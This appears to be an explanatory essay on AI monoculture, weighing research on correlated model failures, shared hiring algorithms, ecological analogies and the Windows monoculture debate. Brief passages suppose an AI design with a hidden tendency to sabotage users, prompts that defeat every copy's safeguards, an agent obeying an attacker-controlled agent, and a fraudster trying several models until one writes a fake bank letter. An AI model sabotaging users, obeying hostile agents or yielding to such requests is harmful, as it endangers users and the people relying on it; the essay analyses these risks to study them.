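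Pairs of models whose text differed more in its patterns failed together less often. After Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning, the rank correlation between difference in patterns and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten sets of questions but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. This correlation accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in the pairs' ranks, so it would be a weak guide to any particular pair. The score for shared failure averaged 0.167 in the 20% of pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 in the 20% with the most different patterns.

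Differences in meaning between models' answers did not predict independent failure. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was −0.019 (interval −0.108 to 0.070). Tieman and Markou argue that models can reach similar meanings in different ways. Two models that both compare time to a river may still get different chemistry questions wrong, and two that prefer different metaphors may have learned the same false fact. The answers also varied little in meaning, which would make a correlation harder to detect.

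Tieman and Markou compared existing models without changing them, so these results are observational. Two models that learned from the same data or the same teacher might write alike and make the same mistakes. In that case, a company could instruct one of them to write in a different style, which would raise its diversity score without making its errors more independent. The study also did not test whether groups of models chosen for their different patterns are more reliable.

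The result also depends on choices in the analysis. Without the shuffling step, pairs of models whose text differed more failed together slightly more often. In another check, the correlation ranged from −0.026 to −0.143 depending on how the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The direction of the result was the same across ten sets of questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but other researchers should repeat the test on new models before anyone uses it to choose a backup.

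### Employers that share a model

Shared errors can also affect people who deal with many organisations, such as job applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms that hire in turn from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter, who makes errors independently of other recruiters, or with a shared algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. They showed that all the firms may choose the algorithm because it is more accurate, yet hire worse applicants overall than if they had all kept their recruiters.

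Suppose two firms each have one job to fill, and there are three applicants, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, the algorithm does so 70% of the time, and both rank that applicant last otherwise. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

| Methods | Chance that each firm gets the outstanding applicant | Chance that either does |
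|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 37.5% | 75% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other a recruiter | 52.5% with the algorithm, 32.5% with the recruiter | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 70% |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Its chance of hiring the outstanding applicant rises from 37.5% to 52.5% if its rival uses a recruiter, and from 32.5% to 35% if its rival uses the algorithm. But when both switch, each has a 35% chance, down from 37.5% when both used recruiters. A second recruiter may notice an outstanding applicant whom the first overlooks, while two firms using the same algorithm overlook the same person. If the algorithm were right more than 75% of the time, sharing it would be better than using two recruiters, because the gain in accuracy would outweigh the loss of a second opinion.

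Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions, using 20 language models to score the applicants. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a different language model, about 20% got none, which is the share expected from between five and six independent firms. Some of this exclusion may be justified, because all the firms were filling the same job. Some applicants were probably unsuited to it, and careful recruiters would also agree to reject many of them.

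Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, argued in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) that applicants can gain on average when firms share an algorithm. The number of jobs stays the same, so if every firm rejects one person, someone else gets the job. Suppose two firms have one job each. If they prefer different applicants, each applicant gets one offer and has a 50% chance of it coming from the firm they prefer. If both firms rank Ann first and Ben second, Ann gets two offers and takes the one she prefers, while Ben gets the other job, which still has a 50% chance of being the one he prefers. The average chance of getting the preferred firm therefore rises from 50% to 75%.

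Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated 60 applicants competing for jobs at 30 firms, each with one opening. On average, the applicants who were hired got the firms they liked best when all the firms used the same language model, but this average excludes applicants who got no job. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. With a shared model, applicants who applied to all 30 firms were about twice as likely to be hired as those who applied to one. They were seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

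How well the firms hired, as measured by the researchers' ratings of the applicants, depended on the models' accuracy as well as their diversity. Firms that used language models hired worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired best when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though those models made more similar errors than models picked at random from all 20.

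## The argument from ecosystems to AI, assumption by assumption

Several writers now warn that AI is becoming a monoculture. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) set out the argument most fully in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their view, civilisation has stayed resilient because its many peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons. They call this the same insurance principle that keeps diverse ecosystems stable, and cite Yachi and Loreau's model. But they warn that people are now handing decisions to a few similar models with overlapping training data, so mistakes once scattered among many people may become shared across a few systems. Chin and colleagues compare the danger to a blight that causes famine where everyone relies on one crop.

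They also describe it as a loss of requisite variety, which conflates two problems. One of their examples fits Ashby's law. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI system that handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Routine queries took under two minutes, but service in unusual cases became much worse, and Klarna went back to hiring people. The system lacked some of the responses the job required, and a single more capable system could have supplied them. Dependence on a few similar models creates a different problem, correlated failure, which making the models more versatile does not solve.

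In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) compares AI with a forest. German foresters in the eighteenth century planted timber trees in straight rows and cleared away the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the method became a world standard. Generations later the soil was poorer, and the trees suffered more from disease and storms. Schmer-Galunder sees the same pattern in AI developers who optimise a few measurable goals and train mostly on English text.

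She also claims that diverse systems are more resilient everywhere in nature, which is too strong. The meta-analysis of 69 sites, for example, found no general benefit of diversity for recovery. The foresters changed the spacing, the undergrowth and the soil along with the mix of trees, so their case doesn't show how much diversity alone mattered. Her best point is that the uniform forest did well for a century, so a few good years with uniform AI are weak evidence that it is safe.

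Tieman and Markou call their use of resilience theory "methodological rather than analogical". They take from ecology the rule that a measure of diversity should predict whether parts with the same function fail separately, then test their measure directly on language models. This approach doesn't require models to resemble species, but its conclusions apply only to what has been tested, which so far is pairs of models answering questions.

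### The premises

The argument from analogy has five steps:

1. Diverse ecosystems withstand disturbances better than uniform ones.
2. The features that protect diverse ecosystems would also protect diverse AI systems.
3. AI systems are becoming more alike.
4. Therefore, AI systems are becoming more likely to fail together.
5. Therefore, society should keep AI systems diverse.

The experiments and field records support the first step only under certain conditions. Most of the disagreement is about the second step, which combines at least six assumptions. The last step needs two further premises: that the drawbacks of diversity are smaller than the harm from the failures it prevents, and that the function it protects is worth protecting.

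| Assumption | Example from ecology | Counterpart in AI | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts share a function | Several kinds of fish graze algae | Several models can answer the same question | Usually |
| Parts respond differently to the threat | One grass has deeper roots than another | One model is right where another is wrong | For some threats |
| Variation is inherited and selected | Survivors pass on their genes | Developers copy what works | Loosely |
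| Something maintains variety | Parasites do most harm to the commonest type | Attackers prefer the commonest product | Weakly |
| Disturbances are not aimed | Drought strikes whatever is growing | Faults and power cuts strike without a plan, but attackers choose | Only for accidents |
| Good parts cover for bad ones | Plants grow into a gap | People vote, check or switch models | Only if someone arranges it |

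### Shared functions and separate weaknesses

General-purpose language models can do many of the same jobs, so redundancy is plentiful. It is lower when a company has built its software around one model and would need months to switch, and it may be absent in a chain of AI agents where each does a different step.

Whether two models respond differently depends on the threat. The hospital in the earlier example checks prescriptions with one company's model and keeps another's as a backup. If a power cut shuts down the first company's data centre, the second model will probably keep working. But a prompt that tricks the first model may also trick the second, especially if both learned from the same teacher model. And if both companies trained on a drug reference that contains an error, both models may repeat it.

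Tieman and Markou suggest comparing AI agents by their whole configuration, including instructions, memory and tools. Two agents that run on different models can still fail together if both look up doses in the same faulty database.

### Inheritance, selection and pressures towards likeness

AI has a rough equivalent of inheritance, because developers reuse data, methods and the outputs of earlier models. It also has a kind of selection, because customers drop models that work badly. But AI can adapt without either. In a population of genetically identical finches, selection can't change the beaks until a mutation occurs. A developer who understands a fault in a model can retrain it, even if it is the only one. The strict requirement for heritable variation therefore doesn't apply to AI.

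Selection by customers can also remove the variety that would help in a crisis. Suppose model A makes one error in 100 prescriptions and model B makes two, but only B would cope with an epidemic of a new disease. Customers who compare the models' results in ordinary years will choose A, and B's developer may go out of business before the epidemic arrives. Natural selection has the same weakness, since a plant gains nothing from drought resistance in wet years. But some plants survive unfavorable years as buried seed, while a discontinued model is useful only if someone keeps its files and can still run it.

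In nature, parasites help maintain variety by giving rare types an advantage. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, describes a similar effect in software. Attackers gain more from attacking a common product, and an infection spreads faster when most of the computers it reaches are vulnerable. The blog calls the extra risk of using a common product a "monoculture penalty", which in principle should push some customers towards rarer products.

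For language models, the pressures against diversity look stronger. Developers train on much of the same public text. Training a leading model is very expensive, which favours a few large companies that can spread the cost over many customers. Smaller developers can save money by distilling an existing model, but their own models may inherit its weaknesses.

Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, in late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models through an API (a connection between programs). If those three had equal shares and very many tiny suppliers had the rest, the effective number of suppliers, calculated from the squared shares, would be about 3.9. Unequal shares or shared errors would lower this number.

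For a remedy, Chin and colleagues look to banking, where regulators sort the most important banks into five grades and require more capital from those in the higher grades. The regulators keep the top grade empty to deter banks from growing into it. Chin and colleagues suggest that AI companies' obligations could also grow with their importance, and that governments could support newcomers. A newcomer that distils the market leader's model would help protect against a power cut at the leader's data centre, but much less against blind spots in the leader's model.

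### Attackers and the need for cover

Unlike a drought, an attacker can look for the weakest model. Suppose a company uses five models, and one of them is vulnerable to a certain trick. If the trick turns up by accident in a message to a randomly chosen model, it works one time in five. An attacker who can try all five models always succeeds. If each model can open only its own department's files, the attacker gets only the files of the vulnerable model's department. If all five can open the whole customer database, the attacker gets all of it, even though the other four models resist the trick.

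A meadow's total yield is the sum of its plants' yields, and when some plants die, the others may grow into the gaps. AI systems make up for each other's failures only if someone arranges it. If one company's model gives a patient the wrong dose, it doesn't help that patient if another company's model gives other patients the right one. Someone has to compare both models' answers for the same patient and have a way to tell which is correct.

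Switching to another model requires spare capacity as well. Suppose three companies serve 40%, 30% and 30% of all requests, and each normally uses 80% of its computing capacity. If the largest fails, each of the others can take on another 7.5% of all requests. Together they can absorb 15 of the missing 40 percentage points, so the other 25 go unanswered even though both remaining models work perfectly.

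### Why uniformity can be safer

Unlike a farmer with susceptible potato plants in the ground, a developer can repair software. When everyone uses the same program, one tested fix can protect them all. Users can also discover a fault sooner, because they are all testing the same program. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed a design that uses this deliberately. Many copies of one program monitor for flaws and attacks, and a copy that detects one alerts the others.

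Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and every model has a flaw that causes one incident per hospital per month. Each developer finds and fixes its model's flaw after 20 reports. If all the hospitals use one model, the reports arrive within about six days, and there are 20 incidents in total. If ten different models serve ten hospitals each, each developer needs two months to collect 20 reports, and there are 200 incidents in total. If each model had a 10% chance of a flaw instead, the expected total would be 2 incidents with one model and 20 with ten, so using one model would still result in a tenth as many incidents.

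This advantage depends on the fault appearing gradually. If it stays hidden and then disables every affected model on the same day, there are no early cases to learn from. The expected number of disabled hospitals is then the same in both arrangements, but the uniform one is far more likely to lose all 100 at once. The advantage also depends on hospitals reporting incidents to the developer and on the repair working. A developer can update a model on its own servers for everyone at once, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

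A faulty repair can spread just as quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Releasing an update to a few users first would reduce this risk but would leave the others unprotected for longer.

Uniformity also lets everyone use the best model available. Suppose the best model is wrong on 1% of questions and several others are each wrong on 10%. Even if the others' errors were fully independent, a majority vote among three of them would be wrong on 2.8% of questions. A vote among five would be wrong on 0.9%, slightly better than the best model, but shared errors would easily reverse that advantage.

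The case for uniformity is strongest where a single harmful act is enough to cause disaster. Suppose each new design has a 1% chance of a hidden tendency to sabotage its users. The chance that at least one system is dangerous is 9.6% with ten independent designs and 1% with ten copies of one design, although if one copy is dangerous, all ten are. Ten designs are much worse if nobody can stop a dangerous system in time, but they may be better if the other systems can detect and contain it, because copies of a dangerous design might not stop each other.

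### The software-monoculture debate

Computer security experts had much the same argument over Microsoft Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that the dominance of Windows endangered whole societies. Windows then had about 94% of the American consumer market. They distinguished redundancy, which protects against random faults, from diversification, which protects against attacks that can reach every copy. They compared diversification to growing more than one crop.

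They also explained why a fix may fail to reach every copy. Microsoft was releasing a patch about every six days. Many ordinary users did not understand patches, while operators of critical systems were afraid to install them without long testing. When the Slammer worm struck in 2003, a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months.

Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government, and claimed that this would remove the risk of monoculture. That claim was too optimistic, because a worm can keep spreading when only half the computers are vulnerable, as blast did in the example of the half-resistant rice field. Four years later, in acmqueue's *The Evolution of Security*, Geer cited simulations in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike.

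In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer, arguing that different systems cost more to buy, run and maintain, and that a company would have to rewrite its own programs for each. He also used biology to support standardising, pointing out that organisms with varied defences share the same basic biochemistry because it is efficient. He added that airlines standardise their fleets rather than buying many types of aircraft as protection against a design fault in one. These examples show that standardising can be worthwhile, but not that its risks are small.

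Both sides later made concessions. In his acmqueue essay, Geer accepted that identical computers are easier to manage and protect at scale, but warned that their protection must then be flawless. He used honeybees as a guide to the right balance. A queen mates with about 12 males, although each mating flight exposes her to predators. In an experiment he cites, colonies with many fathers caught a disease as often as colonies with one, but less severely. This supports diversity within a colony, which can survive losing some workers. It doesn't show how many operating systems a company should use, especially if an attacker needs only one infected computer to steal all the company's data.

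Schneier co-wrote the 2003 report, but he conceded more in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He noted that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and antivirus software. He also argued that diversity requires more expertise, and that experts can make one system safer than less skilled staff can make two. Two or three kinds of system give little of the protection that hundreds of potato varieties do, and an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest part. Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought that protecting the existing systems mattered more.

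The clearest analysis came from a 2007 workshop on the US Air Force's plan to give its desktop computers nearly identical software. Fred Schneider and Ken Birman's workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), separates three kinds of attack. The last column of the table below gives possible counterparts in AI.

| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniformity | Possible AI counterpart |
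|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a computer | Helps, because experts can prepare one safe set-up | An agent has permission to delete files it only needs to read |
| Technology | Flaws in the program itself | Harms, because every copy has the same flaw | One prompt defeats the safeguards of every copy |
| Trust | Computers that trust others in their group | Helps, because there are fewer kinds of weak point | An agent obeys a message from another agent that an attacker controls |

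Schneider and Birman recommended the uniform set-up because workshop participants believed configuration attacks were the most common, though the participants had no data on how common each kind was. Schneider and Birman also expected attackers to turn to the other two kinds once configuration attacks became harder. Evidence about past attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the right amount of diversity.

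Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommended automated diversity against technology attacks and defended combining it with a monoculture as a sensible approach. The operating system places parts of a program at random locations in memory, so each computer runs the same program with a different hidden layout. An attack that relies on a particular location will usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. This protection does not always work, and a crash may itself be disastrous for a system that must keep running.

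Geer could also claim this as a success. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that he felt "total vindication" when Microsoft announced that it would build such scrambling into Windows Vista. The compromise kept computers uniform for the people who managed them but varied a detail that attackers relied on. The rice growers of Niigata did much the same with nearly identical lines that differ in their resistance to blast.

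AI has no proven equivalent that takes as few resources. Giving copies of one model different personas, for instance, added little accuracy in the experiments described earlier. This may be because a model's abilities and weaknesses come from the same learned numbers, which makes it harder to vary one without the other. An operating system can freely change a program's location in memory because the location has no effect on what the program does.

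### From varied outputs to varied failures

Some calls for diversity concern what models express rather than when they fail. Schmer-Galunder wants AI to draw on more languages, cultures and ideas of what a person is. People may reasonably want AI that understands their way of life, so her case does not depend only on robustness. But a wider range of views would not necessarily stop models from making the same mistake about a drug dose.

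Tieman and Markou's data give little support for that inference. Their score for shared failure was 0.141 in the fifth of model pairs whose answers were most alike in meaning, and 0.139 in the fifth whose answers differed most. When they held accuracy and differences in textual patterns constant, pairs that differed more in meaning failed together slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.160. The two measures of difference overlap heavily, so Tieman and Markou warn against concluding that variety in meaning is harmful.

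Training a model on neglected languages might still make its failures more independent, because it would learn from different data. The protection would then come from the new data, and the varied outputs would only be a sign of it. Instructing an existing model to express a wider range of opinions would produce similar outputs without the new data or the protection it provides.

### From robust to desirable

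A system can also be robust in doing something harmful. Suppose a fraudster wants help writing a convincing letter from a bank, and each available model refuses such requests 90% of the time. With one model, the fraudster has a 10% chance of getting help. With ten models that refuse independently, the chance that at least one complies is 65%, but if all ten refused the same requests, it would still be 10%. The fraudster has an any-part system, which succeeds if any one model complies, so variety among the models helps the fraudster in the same way that it would help a hospital guard against a model's failure.

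Variety can also make a bad decision harder to reverse. If one widely used model starts giving dangerous medical advice, its developer can correct it for everyone. If thirty developers have independently trained models that give the same advice, because it was standard when their data were written, a regulator has to persuade all thirty to correct it. Having many suppliers then makes the error harder to fix without giving patients any variety in the advice.

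Chin and colleagues treat control as relative, since one group can control a situation that another has lost control of. Their goal of resilience is relative in the same way. A government that wanted to withdraw a dangerous capability could do so more easily with three companies than with thirty, while a citizen who feared that government might prefer thirty.
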